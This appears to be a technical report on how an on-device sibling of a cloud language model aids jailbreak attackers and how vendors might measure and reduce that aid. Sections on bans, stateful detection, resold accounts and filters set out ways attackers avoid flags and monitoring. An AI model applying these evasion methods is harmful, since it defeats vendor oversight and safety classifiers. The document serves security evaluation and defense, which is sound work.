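The phone model has a clear advantage over distillation because an attacker can extract and study it without querying the cloud model. Distillation takes tens of thousands of queries before the attack on the target begins. The phone model could therefore add a lot for an attacker limited to a few hundred queries, but may add little for one who can send 100,000 and build a surrogate by distillation.

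However, a distilled surrogate can be more up to date than the model on a phone. The attacker trains it to imitate the cloud model's current answers, and can repeat the process after the vendor changes that model.

It is uncertain how well the method would work against a leading cloud model. The largest teacher in the experiments had 27 billion parameters, and its student was about half that size. A student hundreds of times smaller than its teacher might not come nearly as close. The vendor's phone model has the same limitation, since it must be small enough to run on a phone. An attacker with rented hardware can choose a much larger student, and Angell and colleagues report that jailbreaks from their larger student models transferred much better after distillation than before. With enough queries, an attacker might therefore build a better surrogate than the phone model.

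## What querying costs an attacker, and the safeguards a sibling does not reproduce

Querying the cloud model costs an attacker money and exposes the attempts to the vendor. The vendor can log each attempt, flag it, tie it to an account and a payment card, and close the account after too many. It can also collect the failed attempts and train its next model against them. The vendor can do none of this while the attacker practices on an extracted on-device sibling, because it sees only the prompts that the attacker eventually sends to the cloud.

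An attacker can practice just as privately on any downloaded model, so privacy alone doesn't count toward the sibling's added attack value (V). The sibling adds value only if it lets the attacker make fewer or safer cloud queries than another vendor's open model would.

### Flagged and harmless queries

Researchers have usually measured query attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this total is a poor guide to cost when the target is a security filter. A photo site hardly notices a thousand holiday pictures, but it may suspend someone after a few indecent ones. They proposed a different measure:

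cost = (Q_total × c_0) + (Q_flagged × c_flagged)

Q_total is the total number of queries, and c_0 is the small cost of each, such as a fee. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the filter classifies as bad, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each of those, including the risk of losing the account.

In 2023, Meta's published rules barred Facebook users from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Yet the site accepted up to 1,000 photos per album. Debenedetti and colleagues used figures like these to guess that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a harmless one.

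Counting only flagged queries, rather than all queries, can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against a commercial nudity detector, an existing attack typically took 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. A version that researchers redesigned to avoid flags took 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. If a site restricted accounts after seven violations, the first attack would use up 25 accounts and the second 12.

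*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that this line of work neglects the cost of harmless queries, even though some of the redesigned attacks make millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues often set this cost, c_0, to zero for simplicity, but they recommended reporting both counts so that others could apply their own costs.

The formula needs some care with language models, because a refusal isn't necessarily a flag. Models also refuse some harmless questions, so a vendor that counted every refusal as a violation would ban ordinary customers. A jailbreak search may therefore produce fewer flagged queries than failed ones.

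An attacker can also avoid flags by building a surrogate from the target's answers. Debenedetti and colleagues expected this approach to draw many flags, because an attacker copying a filter has to show it plenty of bad content. Angell and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it needs only harmless questions, though many of them.

### An example with an assumed ban

If a vendor closes an account after 20 flagged queries and flags every query in an attack, an attაck that takes 800 queries needs 40 accounts, and one that takes 14 needs only one account. The 20-query threshold is an assumption, not any vendor's known rule. Hong and colleagues measured averages close to 800 queries with an independently trained surrogate and close to 14 with a quantized copy of the target.

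| Flagged queries before a ban (assumed) | Accounts for 800 queries | Accounts for 14 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | 3 |
| 20 | 40 | 1 |
| 100 | 8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

The sibling saves an attacker 39 accounts under the 20-query rule and none under the 1,000-query rule, so its value depends heavily on how strict the vendor is. It also depends on the kind of sibling. A distilled ResNet18 is more like a phone's language model than a quantized copy is. At Hong and colleagues' exact averages, an attack with the distilled ResNet18 would use 38 accounts and one with the independent surrogate would use 44, a difference that would hardly change an attacker's plans.

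Nasr and colleagues' search attack on the language model GPT-5 Mini took a median of 58 queries when it succeeded. At 20 queries per account, a typical success would use three accounts, and a failed search of 800 queries would use 40.

Bans can also magnify a difference in transfer rates. A prompt prepared on another model can still draw a flag if it fails on the cloud model, although Debenedetti and colleagues call transfer attacks perfectly stealthy. Suppose prompts prepared on the sibling work on the cloud model 25% of the time and prompts prepared on an unrelated open model work 1% of the time. If each try is independent, the attacker can expect 3 failures before the first success with the sibling and 99 with the unrelated model. If every failure draws a flag and an account is banned after 20 flags, 3 failures lead to no bans, while 99 lead to four and leave a fifth account one flag short.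 Real tries aren't independent, since some requests fail with every prompt, so the unrelated model could do worse than this or never succeed.

### Recognizing an attack from a series of queries

A service can also look for attacks in the pattern of a user's queries, even if no single query seems suspicious. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector based on the observation that query attacks involve long runs of nearly identical pictures. The detector keeps each user's recent queries and converts every picture into a short list of numbers, using a network trained to give similar pictures similar lists. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from that user and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is too small, the service treats the user as an attacker and closes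 the account. The researchers set the limit so that about one in a thousand ordinary pictures would cause a false alarm.

They then attacked a CIFAR10 classifier through this detector and counted the alarms, each of which would lose the attacker an account. One standard attack needed about 14,700 queries per success and set off 288 alarms. Another needed 325,000 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks set off about one alarm every 51 queries, which is about as fast as a detector that needs 50 earlier queries can respond.

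Attacks that the researchers adapted to escape detection did better but still set off at least 82 alarms per success. The attack that set off 82 first trained a small surrogate on the target's answers, and it succeeded on only 14% of pictures. Chen and colleagues took its lower alarm count as a sign that surrogates might make query attacks harder to notice. They didn't test an attacker who already had a good surrogate.

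Such an attacker could avoid detection without trying to, because an attack that finishes in 14 queries ends before the detector has 50 earlier queries to compare. This kind of monitoring hinders long searches much more than short ones, so it limits an attacker without the sibling more than one who has it. V could therefore go up even though the service as a whole has become harder to attack.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their detector can't detect transfer attacks, and they combined it with a defense that can stop some of them, which was to train the classifier on altered pictures prepared on other models. The most successful of three transfer attacks caused errors on 74% of pictures before this training and 14% after it. But the classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures rose from 8% to 15%, an increase few vendors would accept for a main product. The attacker's surrogate in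 this test had the same training data as the target but not its weights, so the result may not hold against a surrogate more closely related to the target.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) notes that these detectors can mistake an innocent run of similar pictures, such as security camera stills, for an attack, and that an attacker with several accounts can get past monitoring that looks at each account separately.

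Chen and colleagues tested only small images and left other kinds of input to future work. A jailbreak search also produces many similar queries, because the attacker keeps rewording one harmful request. But people with ordinary questions reword them too when they don't like the answer, so a vendor would probably have to tolerate more repetition in a chat service than in an image filter.

### Bans and replacement accounts

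Vendors ban accounts in large numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and, in July 2026, 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. In that last period, 398,000 users appealed and about 42,000 won.

These totals cover every violation of Anthropic's policies, including use from countries where it doesn't offer Claude, so they aren't a count of people attempting jailbreaks. Part of the eightfold rise may come from Anthropic closing many accounts that belonged to the same few operators. The totals also don't show how many flagged queries an account typically makes before Anthropic closes it, a number assumed in the example above.

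A banned attacker can get another account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its customers' traffic, which made misuse harder to detect. Three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of nearly 700 per account. Most of those prompts would have looked harmless individually, so accounts that sent jailbreak attempts might have been banned sooner.

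The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also sees attackers using resold access. Johnson (2026), in the CyberScoop article *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the agency has observed a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026. Its officials attributed the attacks' speed and low cost to automated hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". They were describing hacking in general and didn't measure how well bans work. Still, if criminals can buy access this way, a ban may be only a small setback.

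Some attackers steal access instead of buying it from a reseller. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Any misuse flags would have counted against the company rather than the thieves.

Vendors can make replacement accounts harder to get. Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts and tightened its checks on the account types resellers most often exploited. Business Today (2026) reported that the company had begun asking for a passport or other government identity document and a live selfie in a small number of cases where a user's activity suggested fraud or abuse. An attacker who can replace an account for a dollar spends $40 on replacements over the 800 queries in the example.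 If each replacement needs a new identity document and a matching face, most people could not get 40 accounts.

Resold access is also less secret than practicing on a local model. Tom's Hardware reports that resellers in China sell access to Claude at up to 90% off and collect what their customers send. The vendor also receives the prompts. It may not learn who wrote them, but it can study any jailbreak they contain and train against it. Cheap accounts therefore reduce the extra cost of a flagged query but don't hide the attempts, so an attacker who wants a new jailbreak to keep working for months still has a reason to develop it locally.

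### The layers around the cloud model

A prompt that works on the on-device sibling has only got past that model's training. The cloud service may also have safeguard classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, a *system prompt* (instructions the vendor places before the user's text), and staff who review suspicious accounts. An attacker who practices on the sibling's weights learns nothing about these.

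Safeguard classifiers have the best evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's tests of classifiers that screen both the user's prompt and Claude's answer, mainly for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. None found one that drew out as much detail as an unguarded model would give. That early version also refused too many harmless requests. A later version cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and adding about 24% to the cost of running the model.

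In the tests, a grading model counted an answer as a success only if it covered a minimum number of topics from a list, so evasive or vague answers failed. This requirement matters for attacks prepared on a small sibling, because many gradient attacks aim only to make the model begin its answer in a compliant way, and an output classifier can still stop the rest.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer design with three parts. One classifier judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, which helps when an attacker has disguised the content so that the answer looks innocent alone. A lightweight first check decides which exchanges need a check that uses more compute. Small detectors called *probes* also read the model's internal states while it works. The probes are fitted to the cloud model's states, which differ from the sibling's, so the attacker has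 no copy to test against. The paper quotes OpenAI's description of a similar first check, a fast classifier that decides whether content is about biology.

Such filters lower an attacker's success with every method, including the sibling. If a filter stopped nine in ten successful jailbreaks regardless of how the attacker had found them, V would fall to a tenth of what it was. But a filter may block a larger share of the attacks prepared on the sibling, because an attacker working there finds out what the filter blocks only after finishing, while one who queries the cloud model can see each blocked attempt and try something else.

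Lochab and colleagues tested a perplexity filter that blocked about two-thirds of the successful attacks using GCG's gibberish strings, but only about a sixth of those using VERA's ordinary-language prompts. Suppose a sibling attack using gibberish strings and a query attack using ordinary language each succeed on 30% of requests without a filter. Reductions of the same proportions would leave the sibling attack at 10% and the query attack at 25%. A plain-language attack prepared on the sibling would probably lose less than GCG did.

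An attacker can also combine the two methods by preparing a prompt on the sibling and adjusting it against the live service. Testing these adjustments again produces flagged queries. If the service returns the same refusal whichever layer stopped the prompt, the attacker may need extra queries to work out what to change. With the sibling, the attacker still avoids the queries needed to get past the model's own training, but not those needed to get past the filters.

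The other two layers, the system prompt and human review, probably affect transfer less. A system prompt changes the text around the attacker's input, which could break an attack string that depends on exact wording. But an attacker can imitate a known system prompt in local tests, and Anthropic publishes some of its own. Human review is usually too slow to stop the first harmful answer. It mostly limits how long a jailbreak stays useful, because it can lead the vendor to close the account and block the method.

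Anthropic's report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 gives a little evidence that stronger safeguards help. Apart from one case of distillation, the operations it describes used Anthropic's less capable models, not Fable or Mythos, which have additional safeguards against harmful hacking. The report covers only a selection of the cases Anthropic detected, so the stronger models may also have been misused without anyone noticing. Attackers may also have chosen the weaker models because they were cheaper.

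Filters block requests only on the subjects they cover. An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon may have to get past several classifiers, while one who wants help with a scam may face little beyond the model's own refusals. The sibling could help the second attacker much more.

### When the same filter is on the phone

Local practice does give an attacker feedback on the cloud filter if the vendor puts the same filter on the device, as in Hong and colleagues' image-filter scenario. The attacker could then do the whole search offline and send only the result. Without a local copy of the filter, Hayase and colleagues' attack on OpenAI's moderation service took 2,000 requests, and Debenedetti and colleagues' attacks on the commercial nudity detector took 79 or 172 flagged queries for a typical picture. Each of those queries would have given a vendor watching for such attacks a chance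 to notice.

The same problem would arise if a vendor shipped its monitoring software. Chen and colleagues kept the network that measures similarity between queries secret. They expected that an attacker would need thousands of fake accounts to learn its behavior from account closures alone, but someone who could extract the network from a phone would not need any.

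## How to measure the added value for one pair of models

The experiments above used different targets, attackers and budgets, so nobody can calculate a particular vendor's added attack value (V) from them. The vendor could measure V with one test, in which a team attacks the cloud model under four conditions that each add one resource. The list of harmful requests and the budget stay the same throughout.

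| Condition | What the team may use |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Direct queries to the cloud model and any published jailbreak |
| Open surrogate | The same, plus the best open model available |
| Distilled surrogate | The same, plus a model trained on the cloud model's answers, collected through its API |
| Sibling | All of these, plus the weights of the on-device model |

If the vendor has published an open model related to its on-device model, as Google has with Gemma 4, the open model belongs in the open-surrogate condition because attackers can get it anyway.

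V is the success rate in the sibling condition minus the best success rate in the other three. The distilled-surrogate condition should be the best of those three, since the team has everything but the sibling. But a team can spend its budget on distillation and do worse than with queries alone, and a sensible attacker would then skip distillation. Using the best of three results biases V downward a little, because the highest of several noisy results is usually partly luck. The tester can avoid this bias by using a pilot on other requests to choose the strongest baseline.

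### Making the conditions comparable

Success rates are only comparable if the attacker had the same number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported 89% success for a new attack, which had 392 tries at each request, and 31% for GCG, which had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 tries. If a team tried 400 prompts from the sibling but only 50 public jailbreaks, much of the difference in success rates could come from the extra tries.

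The queries-only condition should include repeating the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at a setting that makes replies unusually varied, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

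Some of those 160 requests weren't really harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of the ten on political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Requests like these tend to succeed in every condition, which lowers V, so the tester should remove them first.

The team also needs good attack methods in every condition. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) prepared prompts on one open surrogate, Qwen3-8B, and sent them to OpenAI's o4-mini. Prompts made with GCG worked 2% of the time, and prompts made with the paper's own method worked 64% of the time. A tester who allowed only GCG could wrongly conclude that open surrogates are nearly useless.

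The team must be allowed to adapt its attacks to the cloud model's replies. If it had to send prompts developed on the sibling unchanged, the test would measure only how well those prompts transfer, not how much the sibling helps the team screen candidate prompts.

People who find a way past a refusal in one condition will remember it in the next. With human attackers, the tester could rotate four teams of similar skill so that no team attempts the same request in more than one condition. Testing with an AI agent is simpler, because it can start every condition with an empty memory. The vendor can also run all four conditions at once, so that the cloud model doesn't change between them.

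Running one condition twice also helps, because it shows how much results vary between identical runs. If two runs of the distilled-surrogate condition differ by 6 percentage points, a 5-point gain from the sibling is weak evidence that it helps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

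### Safeguards and flagged queries

The tester should run every test twice, first with the cloud service's safeguards on and then with them off. The first run shows what a real attacker would gain, and the second shows whether the on-device model helps to get past the cloud model's own training.

One result can't be worked out from the other, because a defense may protect some models much better than others. Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, added a defense called RobustKV to several open models. The defense cut one attack's success rate from 45% to 11% on Gemma 2 9B, but only from 49% to 29% on Vicuna 7B.

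The budget should limit total queries and flagged queries separately, and both limits should apply to the whole campaign rather than to each request. Distillation takes many harmless queries, but the attacker only has to do it once. Angell and colleagues used 52,000 questions, or about 173 per request if the team attacks 300 requests with the same surrogate.

Since V depends on the budget, the tester needs to measure it with at least one small budget and one large one. The first few hundred queries of a large-budget run can't replace a small-budget run, because a team that expects 100,000 queries will plan differently.

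### How many requests the test needs

Suppose the attacker succeeds on 10% of requests without the sibling and 15% with it. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the *power*) and accepts a 5% chance of seeing one where none exists (the *significance level*). If the two conditions use separate, unrelated sets of requests, the number needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

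The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The bracketed term is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 680. The formula is a special case of one that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives for comparing two language models.

Using the same requests in both conditions usually reduces this number, because it removes the variation between easy and hard requests from the comparison. Let g be the share of requests that succeed only with the sibling and l the share that succeed only without it. The bracket then becomes g + l − (g − l)², which is small when most requests have the same outcome in both conditions.

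| Succeed only with the sibling | Succeed only without it | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | about 150 |
| 7% | 2% | about 275 |
| 10% | 5% | about 465 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | about 680 |

The difference is 5 points in every row. In the last row, success in one condition is independent of success in the other, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of requests needed. The figure of 150 requests is slightly too low, because the conditions would differ on only seven or eight of them, and the formula is rough for such small counts.

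Pairing matters because the standard collections of harmful requests are small. Angell and colleagues used 313, and HarmBench has 400. The usual test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains, uses only the items on which the two conditions disagree. In the earlier example of 100 requests, the sibling added five successes and lost none. All five differences would go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time, so even this result would narrowly miss the 5% significance level.

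Several things can push the number of requests up:

- **Related requests.** Ten versions of a question about phishing don't provide ten independent results. Miller found that allowing for related questions could make the margin of error three times as large.
- **More comparisons.** Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that comparisons among several models need a correction as well as pairing. If the tester compares the sibling condition with all three others and divides the 5% among them, 680 becomes about 910. Naming one baseline in advance avoids this.
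- **Few independent runs.** An automated search can succeed or fail by luck. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran a search three times against Gemma 4 and got success rates of 3%, 69% and 3% on copyright requests. With three runs per model, the statistical test that Mitra used can't reach the 5% level however large the difference.

Repeating the whole attack on each request reduces the noise. In an example from Miller, averaging two answers to each question cuts the variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. The tester has to average the repeats, because counting a request as a success if any repeat worked would give the attacker extra tries.

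To show that the sibling adds little, the tester should decide beforehand what gain would be too small to matter, say 5 points, and check that V plus its margin of error is below that. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small test will often miss a real one. If 10 of 300 requests succeed only with the sibling and 10 only without it, V is 0 with a margin of about 3 points either way, which rules out a 5-point gain. At the same rates, 100 requests would give a margin of just over 5 points, which would not rule it out.

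### Errors that mislead

Many studies count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is vague, wrong or harmless. Mitra found that this overstated harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16 but direct attacks by a factor of only 2 to 3, so it could make a sibling used for transfer look much more useful than it is.

A stricter judge can still favor one condition. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation:

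measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

Suppose the true success rate is 10% both with and without the sibling, and the judge recognizes 90% of real successes. If the judge wrongly counts 2% of failed ordinary-language attacks as successes, the measured rate is 10.8%. Gibberish strings can make a model produce confused replies that judges mistake for harmful ones. If the judge wrongly counts 8% of failed gibberish attacks as successes, the measured rate is 16.2%. Comparing a sibling condition that relied on gibberish with an ordinary-language baseline would then show a false gain of more than 5 percentage points.

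People should therefore recheck a sample of replies from each condition without knowing which condition produced them. For *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), which ran public jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 and other models, one person rechecked 10% of replies, or about 80 per model. Checking with a larger model also helps, though it may only show how uncertain the labels are. When Mitra used a 70-billion-parameter model to review 46 replies that a smaller model had labeled harmful, it labeled 34 of them harmful.

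Another mistake is to report success only for attacks that had already worked on the surrogate. The 64% success rate for o4-mini comes from prompts that had succeeded on Qwen3-8B. If such prompts existed for only half of the requests, the attacker would succeed on 32% of the full list. Angell and colleagues also averaged only over jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate. That suits their question of what predicts transfer, but distillation can change which jailbreaks are strong enough to be included, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean more total successes.

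Tan and colleagues divided by the total number of prompts but counted a success only if the prompt worked on both the source and the target. This can understate the threat, because a prompt that works on the cloud model is useful to an attacker even if it failed on the surrogate. For V, the right measure is the number of successes on the cloud model divided by all requests attempted.

The largest error is to compare an attacker who has the sibling with one who has no surrogate at all. This comparison made every sibling look valuable in Hong and colleagues' image experiments. Tan and colleagues avoid the error by grouping rival attacks according to what the attacker knows. But they score each attack separately, so their results don't show how often an attacker who combined the attacks would succeed.

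### Whether anyone has run the test

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of this kind on a real pair of on-device and cloud language models. Hong and colleagues' two commercial pairs were image classifiers, and Guyomard and colleagues attacked the on-device classifier they had extracted but not a cloud counterpart. OpenAI compared its open gpt-oss models with its cloud model o4-mini on known jailbreaks and found them about equally resistant. That comparison doesn't measure transfer, because two models can each resist 90% of jailbreaks and fail on entirely different ones.

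In the closest published experiment, Xiang and colleagues attacked four closed models that accept images and text. For three of them, the surrogate was a smaller open model from the same vendor.

| Closed target | Open surrogate | Same vendor? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | Qwen2-VL-7B | Yes | 51% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | GLM-4V-9B | Yes | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 3 | Yes | 46% |
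| GPT-4o | MiniGPT-4 | No | 55% |

The unrelated pair did better than two of the related ones, but the targets differ, so this isn't evidence against the idea that lineage helps. Xiang and colleagues also paired surrogates and targets at random. They report that their chosen pairs worked better, which supports that idea, but they give no figures. They had no queries-only condition, so the rates don't show how many requests the closed models would have answered without the surrogate's help.

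Only the vendor can run the full test without outside help, because it can switch off the safeguards, see which queries its systems flagged and supply the on-device weights so that nobody has to extract them. An outside evaluator such as the UK AI Security Institute could do the same if the vendor gave it that access.

University researchers could run a partial version, using Gemma 4 in place of Gemini Nano 4 and a cloud Gemini model as the target. They would have to leave the safeguards on and count refusals and closed accounts instead of flags. They could also run all four conditions on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B, treating the larger model as if they could only query it and adding their own safeguards. That would show whether a distilled small model adds anything in a realistic pair, but not how much it adds against a particular vendor's service.

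## How a vendor can make the two models differ, and what tests found

A vendor that ships an on-device model can try to make it a poor surrogate for the cloud model by training it to respond differently to small changes in its input. Deliberately reducing the similarity between the two models is called *divergence*. Hong and colleagues designed a divergence method called *similarity-unpairing* and tested it on their image classifiers. The method made several on-device models much less useful to an attacker, but it can't reduce the attacker's success below what other surrogates allow.

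### How similarity-unpairing works

Hong and colleagues first looked for a similarity measure that predicts how much an on-device model helps an attacker. They compared the two models' outputs, activations (the internal state just before the final answer) and *input gradients* (gradients with respect to the picture). Similarity between input gradients predicted the attacker's success best. Quantized and pruned copies had the input gradients closest to the server model's, and attacks became much less effective once gradient similarity fell below about 0.4.

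The method makes this similarity part of what the on-device model is trained to minimize:

loss = E(f′) + λ · average of cos(∇E(f), ∇E(f′))

Here f is the server model, f′ is the on-device model, and E is the ordinary training error, which is high when a model mislabels pictures. ∇E is the input gradient. The cosine ranges from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones, and λ sets the weight of the similarity.

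Training starts from a finished model. For each batch of pictures, the vendor computes the on-device model's error and both models' input gradients, then adjusts the on-device model's weights to reduce the total. The server model doesn't change. Hong and colleagues did this for 20 passes through the data, a tenth as many as they used to train the server model.

The first test used a full-size copy of the CIFAR10 server model. When the copy was fine-tuned without the penalty, an attacker who held it needed 29 queries on average and always succeeded. With λ set to 1, the average rose to 3,412 queries and the success rate fell to 15%, while the copy's accuracy fell only from 92% to 91%. But λ has to be set correctly. At 0.1, the attack still always succeeded, with an average of 135 queries. At 10, the copy's accuracy fell to 72% and the attack succeeded on 97% of pictures.

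Penalizing similar outputs worked less well, and the attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time. Penalizing similar activations didn't work at all. The attack never failed and needed only 17 to 36 queries. Hong and colleagues suggest that two models can learn the same features but store them in a different order. If one model records "has wings" in position 3 and the other in position 7, their activations look dissimilar even though both models respond to the same pixels. Penalizing similar activations could therefore reorder the features without changing what fools the model. The similarity measure also can't compare activations of different lengths, so it can't be used with many small model designs.

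### Results on models small enough to ship

A full-size copy is too big for a phone, so Hong and colleagues combined unpairing with their methods for making small models. They could unpair before, during or after shrinking the model, and unpairing afterwards was usually best. When they unpaired first and then quantized, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 91% to 68%. Doing both at once cut it to 47%, because it is hard to give one model very different gradients in its full and 8-bit forms.

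The table shows the results of unpairing last. Each cell gives the figure before and after.

| On-device model | Its accuracy | Attack success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized, CIFAR10 | 91% → 91% | 100% → 74% | 14 → 1,132 |
| Pruned, CIFAR10 | 88% → 91% | 100% → 81% | 20 → 881 |
| Distilled ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 88% → 84% | 85% → 43% | 752 → 2,337 |
| Distilled NASNet, CIFAR10 | 82% → 88% | 62% → 78% | 1,714 → 1,114 |
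| MobileNetV2, CIFAR10 | 93% → 92% | 89% → 75% | 580 → 1,173 |
| SqueezeNet, CIFAR10 | 89% → 87% | 67% → 73% | 1,547 → 1,345 |
| Quantized, ImageNet | 76% → 73% | 100% → 97% | 13 → 240 |
| Pruned, ImageNet | 73% → 74% | 100% → 98% | 12 → 64 |

The method helped most with the CIFAR10 copies that keep the server model's weights and with the distilled ResNet18. On ImageNet, it slowed attacks but barely made them less successful. Hong and colleagues think longer training or larger steps would help there, but when they extended the fine-tuning of a full-size ImageNet model to 25 passes, the attack still needed only about 170 queries.

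Two of the small models became better surrogates after unpairing. The attack success rate rose from 62% to 78% with the distilled NASNet, and from 85% to 94% with ResNet18 when unpairing was done before or during distillation. These figures, from the paper itself, contradict its claim that unpairing reduces vulnerability however it is combined with distillation. The NASNet also became six percentage points more accurate, so the extra training may have brought it closer to the server model. Fine-tuning it for the same length of time without the unpairing penalty would have shown whether that was the cause.

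### The limit set by other surrogates

The same attack succeeded 15% of the time with the unpaired full-size copy and 28% of the time with no surrogate. The copy's gradients made the attack less successful, so an attacker who noticed would stop using the copy. Against the CIFAR10 server model, the attacker could instead use an independently trained ResNet50, which gave a success rate of 82%.

Unpairing the quantized copy therefore cuts the attacker's success from 100% to about 82%, not to 74%, because the attacker switches to an independent model as the surrogate. The copy added 18 percentage points to the attacker's success before unpairing and adds roughly nothing afterwards, though it could still add a few successes on pictures where the independent model fails. The average number of queries rises from 14 to about 864, which may matter more to a vendor that bans accounts.

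On ImageNet, unpairing reduced the quantized copy's advantage over an independent ResNet50 only from 13 percentage points to 10. Attacks using the unpaired copy succeeded on 97% of pictures with 240 queries, while attacks using the ResNet50 succeeded on 87% with 650.

The distilled ResNet18 has the largest fall in the table among models a vendor might ship, but unpairing could remove only its 3-point lead over the independent model. Unpairing also lowered accuracy by 4 points.

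The limit is uncertain because independent surrogates vary. In a separate experiment, Hong and colleagues trained a new model from scratch without any penalty, and the attack succeeded on 95% of pictures. An attacker who trains several surrogates can keep the best one. The sibling then gives the attacker less additional help, so making the two models diverge prevents less.

### Stronger attacks and repeated releases

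Hong and colleagues tested the unpaired models with the same attacks as before and did not determine whether someone could design an attack that gets around the defense. This gap is serious because Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the language-model defenses they studied by adapting their attacks to each one.

The penalty keeps falling as the cosine goes below zero, so training could produce gradients that point in opposite directions. An attacker could then reverse the on-device model's gradient and use it to guide the attack. That probably didn't happen in these experiments, because the query attack checks directions against the server model and would also have benefited from a reversed gradient. A vendor could avoid the problem by penalizing both positive and negative cosines, so that the penalty is lowest when the cosine is zero.

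An attacker could also try to undo the unpairing by training the on-device model on the cloud model's answers. Angell and colleagues found that this kind of distillation makes attacks on language models transfer better, but nobody seems to have tried it on an unpaired model. The training would take many queries, though an attacker who starts from the vendor's own small model might need fewer than one who starts from an unrelated model.

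Hong and colleagues also leave open the effect of updates. When a vendor updates its on-device model, an attacker can keep the old versions. Each version may differ from the cloud model in its own way, so an input that fools all of them is more likely to exploit a weakness they share with the cloud model.

*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem, in which attackers steal a company's image classifier, the company replaces it with a new version, and the attackers steal that one too. The company wants each new version to resist attacks prepared using all the earlier ones together. Ding and colleagues point out that an attacker who holds several versions can combine them, so it isn't enough for attacks to transfer poorly between each pair.

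Ding and colleagues also explain why some obvious ways of making models differ give little assurance. Models that start from different random weights, or see the same data in a different order, tend to learn much the same thing. A different architecture may help, but each task has a limited number of good ones, and switching isn't guaranteed to make attacks transfer less. Training several models together to be different also has limits. With one such method they cite, attacks still transferred between pairs of models 79% of the time when five were trained at once.

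In Ding and colleagues' own method, the vendor trains each version with synthetic pictures unrelated to the task added to each category's examples. Each version learns to associate different extra features with each category, so different inputs fool it. An earlier paper, *Post-breach Recovery* (2022), chose the extra pictures at random and relied on a filter to catch transferred attacks. Ding and colleagues instead search for extra data that makes each new version differ most from the old ones. They report much better resistance than earlier methods on three sets of pictures: objects, medical images and faces.

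A vendor could use this method by training its on-device model with extra data that wasn't used to train the cloud model. But it would have to train the on-device model from scratch, rather than shrink the cloud model and keep its weights. Like unpairing, the method protects only against attacks prepared on the vendor's own earlier models, and an attacker can still use someone else's.

### Hardening the models instead

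A vendor might try to avoid the problem by making one or both models resistant to altered pictures. The standard method is *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks the model with altered pictures during training and teaches it to label them correctly.

Hong and colleagues hardened the CIFAR10 server model this way, which lowered its accuracy from 91% to 80%. The query attack's success rate fell from 100% to 64% with a quantized copy, and from 82% to 49% with an independent surrogate. Hardening therefore made the server model safer overall, but it reduced the copy's advantage over the surrogate only slightly, from 18 percentage points to 15.

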